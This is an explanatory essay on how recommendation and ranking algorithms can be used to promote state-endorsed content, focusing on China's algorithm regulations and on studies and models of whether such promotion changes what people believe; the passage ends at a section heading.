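# Using ranking algorithms to instill state-endorsed values, and the evidence on its effects

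## How a ranking system promotes content, and how an effect on belief is measured

A ranking system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees in a feed, a trending list or a search page. Most such systems favour whatever the user is likely to click, watch or share. A government can also issue a mandate, which is an order for platforms to favour something else. Approved content is material that a government wants spread, whoever made it. Since March 2022, China has required platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", the official term for uplifting content that fits the state's values. These quotations come from *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation by DigiChina, a Stanford project.

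A platform may obey a mandate without changing anyone's mind, and people may adopt official views for reasons unrelated to their feeds. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know something about how a platform selects and orders posts and what a study would have to measure.

### How a feed comes together

A large platform has too many posts to score each one for every user at every visit, so it ranks them in stages. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay for non-specialists, software usually starts by narrowing the posts to a few hundred candidates. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts. Further rules reorder the results, for instance to keep one prolific account from filling the screen.

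X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its code, so outsiders know unusually well how it ranks posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through the 2025 version. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Multipliers then adjust the total. At the default settings, a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score. LinkedIn's engineers describe much the same sequence in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, also describes much the same sequence. It opened a website about its algorithm in March 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm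 amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). Pandaily's *China's Next Wave* gives Douyin's formula as the predicted probability of an action times the value the company assigns to that action.

People at the company set those weights and can change them. In August 2026, X published weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Such a change lowers the score of a post that is likely to draw replies, even though the post itself is the same.

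### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a feed has three candidates to rank, two entertainment videos and one approved video. Each video's score is the engagement the platform expects, so a score of 0.30 means 30 expected interactions per hundred showings.

| Video | No boost | Boost of 0.08 | Boost of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment A | 0.30 (1st) | 0.30 (1st) | 0.30 (2nd) |
| Entertainment B | 0.26 (2nd) | 0.26 (3rd) | 0.26 (3rd) |
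| Approved video | 0.20 (3rd) | 0.28 (2nd) | 0.32 (1st) |

A boost of 0.05 would not have changed the ranking, because a score of 0.25 would still come last. Boosting the video does not change the audience's tastes, so with the approved video on top, the platform expects 0.20 from that slot instead of 0.30. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, and many never reach the bottom, which makes the top slot valuable to governments as well as advertisers. It also means the platform can't recover the full loss of 0.10 from the displaced videos lower down, as it would if users looked equally hard at all three slots.

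Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, ranks its content feed with nearly the same arithmetic. *Uniboost* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the final score as *y* + Σ(*w*·*y* + *b*), where *y* is an item's predicted value and each promotional plan that covers the item adds a multiple *w* of that value plus a fixed amount *b*. The example above has one plan, with *w* at zero and *b* at 0.08 or 0.12. Because the terms add, engineers can calculate the loss from each plan. When they dropped the plan with the worst return, viewing time rose 3.49%. These plans promote advertising and new videos, but the same calculation would work for patriotic videos, so a platform with such a system could calculate fairly exactly what it loses by obeying a mandate to promote them.

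Adding points is only one way to promote content. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for others. Doubling would raise the approved video's score in the example to 0.40. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts were no longer running in the 2025 version. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes a quota reserved for new videos in Facebook's short-video feed. TikTok staff could also promote a video by hand, which they called heating, by entering the number of views they wanted the system to deliver. Heated videos made up 1 to 2% of the videos users saw each day, according to internal documents cited in The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. TikTok gave a figure of 0.002% of videos in the main feed, according to Deseret News' *TikTok employees can control what goes viral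 through heating button*. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 500, though they may not measure the same thing, and outsiders could check neither.

Newer designs may be even harder to inspect. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has moved part of its traffic to a single model that generates recommendations directly. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how its engineers build the platform's goals into the reward that trains the model. To show fewer videos from content farms, they reduced the reward for such videos above a set share. Exposure to these videos fell by 9.59%, and watch time held steady. A larger reward would presumably promote a category just as smoothly, and an auditor looking for a boost in the final scoring step would not find one.

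### What promotion is, and where it happens

Promotion here means giving content more exposure than it would get if ranked by predicted engagement alone. Lazar (2024), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, points out that any talk of amplification presupposes a baseline, and that the choice of baseline is open to dispute. Ranking by predicted engagement is hardly neutral, but using it as the baseline distinguishes an approved video that tops the feed because it was promoted from one that tops the feed because audiences love it, even though the two look identical on a screen.

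Unlike censorship, which removes content, promotion leaves everything online and changes who sees it. Because a feed has limited length, promoting one item always pushes another down, as happened to entertainment video B. Demotion, which means deliberately ranking a post lower, can have nearly the same effect as removal. In a simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a 10% cut in the chance that a user sees a post in the feed barely changed the post's reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold.

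Producing propaganda is different from promoting content through a ranking system. A platform can promote a farmer's cheerful harvest video that no official commissioned, while a state broadcaster's documentary may get no boost from its algorithm. The number of posts by state outlets therefore measures production but is weak evidence of promotion.

Platforms rank content in several places besides the feed. One is a trending list, such as the Hot Search List on the Chinese platform Weibo, which is a public list of popular topics whose order the platform can alter. Platforms have a great deal of freedom in choosing what appears in "watch next" panels, like the column beside a YouTube video, but less in search results, where the user's own words constrain what they can show. The Chinese provisions mention front pages, hot search terms, topic lists and pop-up windows.

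### Four links between an order and a changed mind

A mandate changes minds through ranking only if four things all happen:

1. The mandate changes the ranking.
2. The ranking changes exposure, meaning what appears in front of users.
3. Exposure wins attention.
4. Attention changes belief.

A platform can claim to promote content without changing its ranking, either by relabelling what it would have shown anyway or by adding a boost too small to move anything. Even a change in ranking may not change exposure. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so a post that rises from 200th place to 150th may still reach nobody. Attention, which Lazar defines as orienting one's mind toward content and processing it to some degree, is scarcer than exposure. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended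 to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Engagement undercounts attention, since people read many things they never click on. Attention also doesn't establish a change in belief, because someone who watches a video to the end may disagree with it or may have agreed with it already.

Some users drop out at each step between promotion and a change of opinion, and these losses multiply. Suppose that, out of every 100 users, promotion shows the approved video to 40 who would otherwise have missed it. Ten of them watch it, and one changes an opinion. The effect is then one in ten among those who watched, but only one in a hundred across all users.

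### What "belief" covers

Studies of effects on belief measure quite different things. After watching a run of promoted videos about soldiers rescuing flood victims, a viewer may form a new factual belief, such as how many people the soldiers saved. The viewer's attitude may shift, for example toward more trust in the army. A change in values would be deeper and extend beyond floods, so that the viewer might rank national unity above a free press. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, here about how many fellow citizens trust the army. Outward compliance is behaviour, such as liking the video, repeating its slogan in class or giving an interviewer the safe answer.

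A ranking system can change what people say in public without changing what they believe. A sceptic who sees the rescue video at the top of a trending list may conclude that everyone else is moved by it, and keep quiet. If the sceptic also hides this doubt in a survey, for fear that it is not anonymous, the result will look like a change of belief. Social scientists call it preference falsification when people state an opinion they do not hold, whether in public or to a survey. Compliance may be enough for a government that mainly wants quiet. The claim that ranking instils values requires evidence of a shift in the values people express when they feel safe, and that shift must still be there some time after the videos stop.

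### How to read the results

People who watch a lot of state news may have supported the state beforehand, so comparing viewers with non-viewers cannot show what effect the news had. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning a treatment at random. The groups then differ beforehand only by luck, so a later gap larger than luck would explain must come from the treatment. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day randomized experiment that reordered people's real X feeds and was completed by 1,256 participants.

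Studies report effects on belief in a few standard units. If approval of a policy goes from 60% to 63%, it has risen by three percentage points, or by 5 percent of its starting level. Many studies use rating scales instead, and a point on one scale is not equivalent to a point on another. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (s.d.), a measure of how much answers vary within a group.

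A feed experiment in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) measured American partisans' animosity toward the other side. The average score was 74.82 for those whose feed was ranked for engagement and 68.96 for those whose feed had certain posts lowered by hand to favour democratic attitudes. The gap is 5.86 points and the standard deviation within the groups is about 21.6, so the effect is 0.27 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a change of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to a point where about 39% of the group is less hostile. That is a respectable effect for about five minutes of scrolling, but the figure doesn't show how long it lasts.

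Chance alone produces some gap between any two groups, so a careful study also gives a confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the 95% intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. For the animosity result, a rough interval runs from 1.5 to 10 points, assuming the 560 or so participants were split evenly across the study's three feeds. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result. When an interval includes zero, there may still be an effect. An interval from −0.02 to 0.02 s.d. rules out any effect large enough to worry about, but one from −0.3 to 0.4 s.d. means the study was too small to tell.

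Some participants never open the app, and others switch back to their old feed. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. In the invented case above, where ten users in a hundred watched and one changed an opinion, it is one percentage point. Dividing that by the share who watched, one tenth, gives an effect of ten points among viewers, provided the promotion changed opinions only by getting people to watch. The intention-to-treat effect usually matters more for judging a mandate, because a government cannot make everybody watch either.

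### Which study tests which link

| Kind of study | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of legal texts | What the mandate demands | Whether any platform changed its ranking |
| Audit of a platform's code | Whether a boost exists | How large it is in daily use |
| Audit of what a platform shows | Exposure | Why the content appeared, and who paid attention |
| Viewing records | Attention | Belief |
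| Experiment that shows people approved content | Attention to belief | Whether they would have met or chosen that content |
| Experiment that reorders a feed | Ranking through to belief | Whether a mandate would alter the ranking that way |
| Study of exposure over years | Lasting change in belief | Which part of a person's media diet did it |
| Survey of users | What people report believing | The cause, and whether they mean it |

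Audits have limits even as evidence of what a platform promotes. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 points at which X's published code depends on information X has withheld, including the live values of its 30 ranking weights. They could establish that paid verification enters the ranking model, but not whether it helps a post. Audits of what a platform shows also face Lazar's baseline problem. To test X during the 2024 American election, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) counts how often an account appears per 1,000 posts in the timelines of one group of test users, such as left-leaning ones, and in those of politically balanced test users. It adds one to each count, divides the first by the second and subtracts one, so an account with 11 appearances against 5 scores +100%. This measures a difference between two audiences, so it would miss a boost that lifted the account equally for both,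 as a nationwide mandate might well do. Results can also depend on how long an audit runs. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), one feed appeared to disfavour left-leaning content by 21.7% relative to another on the first day, but over the first week the gap was 6.2% and no longer distinguishable from zero.

Experiments that change only some people's feeds do not test the collective effects of a mandate, which reaches all users at once, along with the people who make videos for them. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate such effects with a model of Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They simulated switching all users to a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows,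 newest first. In every month of the simulation, users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and audiences overlapped more. An earlier experiment that gave individual Facebook and Instagram users such a feed found no detectable change in polarisation. The two results are compatible because the model tracks whom people retweet and does not include their beliefs.

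## What Chinese rules require of ranking systems

Chinese platforms began promoting approved content before China had a general rule about ranking. In 2018 Weibo suspended its hot search and hot topics lists for a week after criticism that it censored too little and promoted vulgar material. The lists returned with a new section called "The New Era", according to South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*. The section recommended positive-energy topics, such as the Communist Party's anti-corruption inspections and China's contribution to world economic growth.

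Douyin created a trending section named Positive Energy. Chen, Kaye and Zeng studied it with the walkthrough method, in which researchers go through an app screen by screen, as a user would, and record what its design leads people to do. They also analysed more than 800 videos from the section and described their tone as "playful patriotism". By June 2018, more than 500 government accounts had posted positive-energy videos on Douyin, which drew over 1.6 billion views. The government had meanwhile permanently shut down several other platforms for "vulgarity", which gave Douyin an obvious motive to promote such videos. The study shows that approved videos had their own section in the app, but it does not show how the main feed ranked them.

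A separate section lets a platform please a regulator without displacing more popular videos from the main feed, as a boost there would. Later rules went further and covered the recommendation systems themselves.

### The rules of 2019 and 2020

*People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, argued for such rules in a 2018 commentary. One app company had put half its workforce on censorship, yet platforms kept failing to control false and vulgar content. The newspaper blamed recommendation systems that considered only users' interests and habits, not quality. It argued that technology was not neutral because "every line of code, every interface represents a choice".

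In September 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for news sites, social media, games and online shops. Companies that personalised content were to build "recommendation systems that promote mainstream values" and let staff override them. According to the South China Morning Post, the draft encouraged content about Xi Jinping Thought, Party policies, socialist core values, Chinese culture, and the country's economic and social progress. The draft also listed content to limit, including sexual suggestion, displays of wealth and celebrity gossip.

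The CAC issued the final version that December, and it took effect in March 2020. Hao's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* gives an English text. The rules sort content into three groups, which Hunton's *Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology Goes into Effect* labels encouraged, prohibited and "to be prevented". Platforms had to delete prohibited content promptly and report it. Article 11 only encouraged platforms to show approved content in prominent places such as home pages and hot searches, but Article 12 required any platform that personalised its feed to build a recommendation model that met the standard in Article 11.

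### The provisions of 2022

The algorithmic recommendation provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC issued them jointly with the authorities for telecommunications, policing and market regulation. They cover personalised feeds, ranked lists and search filters, as well as software that assigns work to delivery riders or generates content.

Article 6 requires platforms to uphold mainstream values and spread positive energy. The provisions define neither term, and the closest to a definition is the 2020 list of encouraged content. Article 11 requires platforms to set up ways for staff to intervene manually, and to "vigorously present" information that fits mainstream values in prominent places, such as front pages and pop-up windows. The 2020 rules had encouraged platforms to present such content there but had not required it.

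In DigiChina's English translation, Article 12 encourages platforms to use "content de-weighting", which could be misread as an instruction about ranking weights. The Chinese term, 去重, ordinarily means removing duplicates. Because "scattering" is mentioned beside it, the article seems to be about keeping similar posts from piling up, and it does not address how much platforms should boost patriotic videos.

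Article 14 forbids platforms from using algorithms to hide information, recommend something excessively, manipulate topic lists or control hot searches in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Yet a platform that moves a positive-energy topic up its trending list to comply with Article 11 is also intervening in the list, presumably to influence opinion. The two articles are consistent only if "manipulation" means intervention for purposes the authorities have not approved. On that reading, Article 14 bars a company from selling a film studio a place on the list, while Article 11 requires it to include the Party's anti-corruption campaign.

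Other articles require services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file their algorithms with the authorities within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment report and a text for publication, but the listed items do not include ranking weights. If the paperwork is complete, officials must issue a filing number within 30 working days, so filing resembles registration more than approval. Such services also need a security assessment, and officials can inspect them and set deadlines for corrections.

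Article 17 requires platforms to offer either recommendations that do not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. Platforms must also let users delete the tags attached to them. These rules do not entitle users to a feed free of content the platform promotes. Someone who turns personalisation off will still see whatever the platform has placed on a trending list, because that list can be the same for everyone.

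The provisions set their own fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some breaches, but not for failing to promote approved content. The fine applies if no other law sets a penalty and either the platform refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

| Article | Duty | Fine set in the provisions? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Uphold mainstream values, spread positive energy | No, other laws and rules apply |
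| 8 | Avoid models that lead users into addiction or overspending | Yes |
| 11 | Present approved content in key positions | No, other laws and rules apply |
| 14 | Do not manipulate lists or search results | Yes |
| 16 | Tell users how recommendation works | Yes |
| 17 | Offer a way out of personalisation | Yes |
| 24 | File the algorithm | Yes |

The table suggests that the drafters attached fines mostly to duties an inspector can check. But a company that promotes too little approved content can still be punished severely. Weibo had its trending lists suspended for a week without any of these provisions.

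### Changes since 2022

In November 2024 the CAC began its next large campaign, pressing platforms to deal with "information bubbles", or "information cocoons", in which a feed keeps serving a user more of the same. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, reports that by May 2025 Douyin had added a tool that let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, had a similar tool and an "Explore More" button. The regulator said Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and the video site Bilibili had made changes too, but an official conceded that some of the new features were ineffective and that recommended content was still of low quality.

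These are mostly controls for users, and none of them is evidence that a platform raised the weight of approved content. The campaign could still help promote such content, because a feed that departs more often from a user's known tastes has more room for things the user did not ask for, whether jazz, astronomy or a documentary about the army. It could equally hinder promotion if users filter out official content. Dou's report doesn't show which happened.

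The 2022 provisions are still in force, with the same duties on filing and opting out, according to *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a guide for companies from the law firm Han Kun. In July 2026 the CAC again sought public comment on a revised draft of the Internet Information Services Measures (*Notice on Again Seeking Public Comment on the Internet Information Services Measures (Revised Draft)*, 2026). The Measures, which date from 2000, are China's basic regulation for online services and rank above the provisions. The draft would expand them from 27 articles to 94 and bring in duties now scattered across dozens of rules, including those on recommendation algorithms, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

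Article 3 of the draft puts online services under the leadership of the Communist Party and the guidance of socialist core values. In Article 23, the state "encourages" platforms and users to spread content that promotes those values, revolutionary culture and national unity. That article, at least, returns to the verb used in 2020.

Another change of verb may matter more. Article 14 of the 2022 provisions forbids manipulating rankings to "influence" (影响) online opinion, while the draft would forbid manipulating them to "disrupt" (扰乱) it, as quoted in CCTV News' *New Draft Measures on Online AI, Protection of Minors and More Open for Comment* (2026). The new wording would remove most of the conflict with Article 11, because a platform that promotes approved content influences opinion but, in the government's eyes, does not disrupt it. The draft would also bar companies from forcing users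 to accept AI-based services, according to Yicai's *CAC Again Seeks Public Comment on the Internet Information Services Measures* (2026). A separate draft law against cyberbullying, also from July, would add duties for recommendation systems, as Conventus Law notes.

Comments on the draft Measures closed on 2 August 2026. Four months later, the revision was still on the government's to-do list, according to an essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* by Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the CAC and is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. In the essay, *Better Serving the Country and Benefiting the People Through Governance of the Online Ecosystem*, Zhuang (2026) writes that platforms have not fully stopped putting traffic before responsibility. He wants them to play a larger part in spreading positive energy, and he announces a "positive energy action plan" without giving its contents.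 He also calls for "optimising" how platforms allocate traffic and for tighter management of hot-search lists.

Those last two aims appear in a passage about cleaning up abuses, next to real-name registration and credentials for people who post on specialist subjects. Zhuang's passage on propaganda is mainly about producing better material, such as formats made for small screens, major themes, and works that internet users will like. The essay therefore confirms that the regulator wants to influence who gets traffic, but it does not describe a plan to boost approved content by changing feeds. Zhuang may intend that, since traffic steered away from rumour has to go to something else.

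### The case for the rules and the case against

Chinese officials say the rules protect the public. They argue that unregulated ranking by engagement rewards vulgarity, keeps people scrolling longer than is good for them, and spreads rumours faster than corrections. Zhuang adds that a foul online environment damages mainstream values and dissolves the social consensus that development needs. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News that the July draft uses mainstream values to harness algorithms. He expects this to curb faked traffic and manufactured trends, and so keep the presentation of information objective and fair.

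Some arguments for the provisions do not depend on sympathy for the Party. Xiong Jie, a technology professional writing for the Chinese news site Guancha, welcomed them in a 2022 article, published in translation by CSIS as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong drew largely on foreign evidence, citing political campaigns that targeted swing voters through social networks, and Twitter's finding that its own algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. Xiong argued that foreign researchers had long proposed audits and off switches, but the large internet companies had never adopted them.

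Zhuang also openly gives a motive that has little to do with protecting users. He quotes Xi Jinping's warning that if the Party cannot pass the test of the internet, it cannot pass the test of governing for the long term.

In a critique of the August 2021 draft, The Diplomat agreed that unregulated recommendation can harm minors, spread misinformation and let companies overcharge loyal customers, and it welcomed the articles on these problems. It objected to the promotion of mainstream values, which it judged paternalistic and authoritarian, and to demoting content that might upset the social order. Regulators could adopt the user protections without these measures. A ban on addictive designs limits what a company may do to its users, whereas Article 6 requires the company to promote mainstream values to them.

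Defenders can reply, as *People's Daily* did, that every ranking already carries values, and users did not vote for the engagement formula either. That is true, and Lazar's point about baselines leads to a similar conclusion, but it shows only that somebody must choose. It doesn't justify giving that choice to an agency whose chief also helps run the Party's propaganda and depends on public opinion of the Party to stay in office.

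The official case is weaker on accountability. Article 30 lets anyone complain to the authorities about a breach. A user could cite Article 6 to complain that a feed contains too little positive energy, but would have almost no basis for complaining that it contains too much, because Articles 6 and 11 set a minimum and no maximum. Article 14's ban on excessive recommendation might support a complaint about excess, but the agencies that wrote the provisions also interpret them.

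The off switch is the best answer to the charge about autonomy, but it has practical problems. The Diplomat predicted that few people would use it, since most either like their feed or won't go to the trouble. Xiong, an IT professional, tried it in March 2022 and took some time to find it in several major apps, even when looking for it. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, the feed then showed no more than three new items a day, with some duplicates on the first page. Xiong suspected that the company was punishing users for opting out, and suggested that personalisation should require consent from the start. This was one person's test in the week the rules took effect, so it is weak evidence about the apps of 2026, though companies still have a commercial incentive to hide the switch.

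### Prominence laws in democracies

Some democracies also order companies to make certain content easy to find. Britain's Media Act 2024 requires major smart-TV platforms to give "appropriate prominence" to the apps of public-service broadcasters, such as BBC iPlayer. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 allowed the broadcasting regulator to make streaming services showcase Canadian programmes, but not to prescribe a particular algorithm. These laws favour a source or a country of origin. An inspector can check whether the iPlayer icon is on the first screen without watching any programmes, and the BBC keeps its place there even when its journalists embarrass a minister. Favouring a value, by contrast, requires someone to judge the message of each item, and a report may fail because it criticises the government. The difference shrinks when the state also controls the source. Article 13 of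 the Chinese provisions forbids platforms to carry news from outlets outside a range that the state determines, so in China control over sources and the promotion of values reinforce each other.

### No published weight, quota or test

The Chinese texts do not specify how much platforms must promote approved content, whether as a ranking weight, a share of the feed or a number of slots on a trending list. In the worked example, a small boost left the approved video in last place and a larger one moved it to the top. A platform could cite either boost as proof that it was spreading positive energy. Officials may give companies figures in private, but almost any level of promotion, even a token one, would be compatible with the published rules.

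The CAC is sometimes more specific. In January 2026 it issued a trial "negative list" of forbidden algorithmic practices for services such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Its targets include unfair pricing and excessive penalties for delivery workers, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reports that by May, 14 platforms had taken 63 measures and made 139 commitments. These totals don't measure results, though couriers can at least see whether a penalty has gone down.

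Vagueness might make a mandate stronger or weaker. A company that cannot tell how much promotion is required may promote more than officials would have asked for, to be safe. Or it may do something visible and easy, such as opening a new section, and leave the main feed alone. Both responses fit the wording, and a company could switch between them as political tension rises and falls.

The rules also don't include a test of whether promotion works. The figures in Zhuang's essay measure activity. He reports that between 2021 and 2025 the authorities removed 828 million pieces of illegal or harmful information and acted against 170 million accounts. For promotion, he cites *Zhisheng*, a production made with the military and the state broadcaster, which had a total reach of more than 7.99 billion across all media, or about seven for each of China's 1.125 billion internet users. That total doesn't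 measure how many people watched to the end or what they thought afterwards. By contrast, the Forum on Information and Democracy, in a report on news pluralism in ranking algorithms, proposes to evaluate interventions separately by what outlets produce, what platforms distribute and what people consume, though not by what people believe.

Xiong explained why such checks are hard even for a regulator with access to the platforms. One banned post online is enough to show that the censors missed something, but a recommendation system's effects appear only in statistics covering a great many users over a long period, so no single post can show that a platform has promoted too little.

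## Theories of why promotion should or should not change minds

The Chinese rules rest on the assumption that people who see more approved content will come to share its values. Scholars of propaganda are less sure, and in some of their theories it keeps people quiet without changing what they think. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) lists several ways propaganda might work, including persuasion, implied threats, capturing attention, arousing nationalism and making people believe that it has influenced others. Almost any of these could explain a rise in a government's approval rating. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out who responds, to what kind of content, and whether they respond in private as well as in public.

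### Viewers who allow for bias

Suppose a viewer thinks a new flood-control policy is as likely to work as to fail. The viewer's prior, meaning the probability held before seeing any news, is then 0.5. An outlet praises the policy with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.6 if it fails. Bayes' rule gives the probability the viewer should hold after hearing praise:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

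The praise has only a small effect because this outlet often praises failures too. If it criticises the policy instead, the probability the viewer gives to the policy having worked drops to 0.2. An outlet that praises every policy leaves that probability at 0.5, since its praise is equally likely whether the policy worked or failed. That can still suit a government whose policy has failed, because honest reporting would have lowered it to zero.

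*Government Control of the Media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2008) models this logic formally. Citizens choose whether to do something the government always wants, such as joining a rally. Acting lowers a citizen's utility by 1 and raises it by *r* only if conditions are good. Citizens initially believe that conditions are good with probability *θ*, which is too low for them to act without news. The government's outlet always reports good news when it is true, and with probability *β* when it is false. After a good report, a citizen's belief rises to *θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*β*).

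Citizens in the model know *β*, and watching takes time, so a more biased outlet has fewer viewers. A government that cares only about getting people to act chooses *β* = *θ*(*r* − 2) / [2(1 − *θ*)], or zero if that is negative. If *θ* is 0.3 and *r* is 3, *β* is about 0.21. Compared with an honest outlet, the audience is then a quarter smaller, but viewers hear good news 45% of the time instead of 30%, and on average 12.5% more people act. If *β* is 0.86, nobody watches. An outlet that sells advertising has another reason to limit its bias, because losing viewers reduces its revenue.

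Gehlbach and Sonin assume that citizens can see how biased an outlet is, which fits feeds badly. Their example is a Kremlin-controlled radio station whose journalists had orders to make half their stories about Russia positive, which a regular listener could work out. Users of a feed can't see that a post has been boosted, and the post may come from an account with no obvious tie to the state, such as a farmer sharing a harvest video. People who discount everything on state television may not think to discount such a post.

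If viewers take a source's bias into account, praise from a habitual critic should move them more than praise from a state outlet, and the most one-sided sources should move them least. In *Competitive Media Capture*, Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2022) reach a similar result with a model where rival lobbyists try to control news channels and viewers discount extreme news.

### Viewers who swipe past

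In Gehlbach and Sonin's model a citizen either watches the news or doesn't, whereas someone using a short-video app can skip one item and carry on. Suppose a platform doubles the approved videos in a feed from 10 to 20 in every 100, and the share the user watches falls from 50% to 35% because the added videos suit them less well. The user then watches 7 approved videos instead of 5, an increase of only 40% for twice the exposure. If the user also gets bored and stops after 70 videos instead of 100, 14 approved videos appear and the user watches about five, as before.

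Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media*, argue that a government cannot solve the problem of scattered online audiences by controlling ranking. Broadcasters had a captive audience when there were few channels. Online, people follow narrow interests, from powerlifting to cat feeding, and a video that one person sees everywhere may never reach another. *People's Daily* has over 100 million followers on Weibo, but no single post reaches them all. If a platform promotes the same state video to everybody, Lu and colleagues argue, many users will swipe past it or spend less time on the app.

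Lu and colleagues argue that a platform can promote government videos without driving users away if the videos are varied. Tens of thousands of government workers, including firefighters and the staff of drug rehabilitation centres, can make videos for many different tastes. The argument is therefore more an objection to promoting uniform content than to promotion itself. Lu and colleagues studied the videos and users' engagement with them, which does not establish how users react when a platform increases promotion.

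A national mandate also leaves users fewer ways to avoid promoted content. A user who switches from Douyin to Kuaishou is still on a platform subject to the same rules, though they can always stop using these apps.

If promotion is limited by people skipping what is promoted, attention to that content should rise by less than exposure to it. Attention should rise least among sceptics, who are the first to skip and whom the government most needs to persuade.

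### Viewers who overlook what the feed left out

Promotion can mislead people even if no post is false. Suppose opinion about the flood-control policy is evenly split across the platform, but the feed shows a user eight favourable posts and two unfavourable ones. The user treats each post as an independent report. A favourable post is 1.5 times as likely if the policy works as if it fails, and an unfavourable post is 1.5 times as likely if it fails as if it works. The two unfavourable posts cancel two of the favourable ones, and the remaining six multiply the odds that the policy works by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. The probability the user assigns to the policy working rises from 0.5 to about 0.92. Another user, who realises that the feed would have shown eight favourable posts whether or not the policy worked, stays at 0.5.

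Economists call the first user's mistake selection neglect. Enke (2020) tested for it in *What You See Is All There Is* by asking participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. For example, someone might see 130, guess above 100, and then see 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two hidden ones must be below 100. Those two average 70 in expectation, so the best estimate for all six is 110.

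Participants knew how the computer chose which numbers to show, had to pass a quiz on it, and earned money for accuracy, but many still averaged only the numbers on the screen. Among those who followed a stable rule, 87% either ignored the hidden numbers completely or corrected for them exactly. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers reduced this neglect by about half. Participants neglected the hidden numbers more when the arithmetic was harder, even when working out a hidden number was no more difficult, which suggests that busy people do not think of the missing information at all.

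People scrolling through a feed don't know the selection rule and earn nothing for being right, so they may do worse than Enke's participants. But they have lived under their government for years and know far more about it than a participant knew about six random numbers.

Enke's computer also selected information to match each person's first guess, as an ordinary personalised feed might, so people who didn't account for the selection moved further in the direction they had started. A mandate tilts every feed the same way, so the same neglect would move the average opinion. If this mechanism is at work, researchers should find large shifts in some users and none in others, and reminding users that the platform selected the posts should shrink the effect.

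### Repetition and familiarity

People may also count one piece of evidence several times. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many participants did not allow for overlap between the signals they received. Such overlap is common in news. If five videos repeat one ministry's press release, they should count as one report, which would move the viewer in the flood example from 0.5 to 0.6. A viewer who counts them as five separate reports ends up at 0.88.

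Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, a pattern called the illusory truth effect. Unlike double counting, this effect does not depend on a mistake about where the statement came from. Telling viewers that the five videos share a source should therefore undo the double counting but leave most of the effect of familiarity in place.

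Lu and colleagues hold that propaganda often needs repeated exposure to work, which is one reason they doubt the value of an occasional hit. They also found that the videos regime-affiliated accounts post on Douyin are rarely copies of one another. This variety makes a common origin harder to notice, so it should make double counting more likely. It may build less familiarity, since viewers seldom hear the same sentence twice.

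### Propaganda as a show of strength

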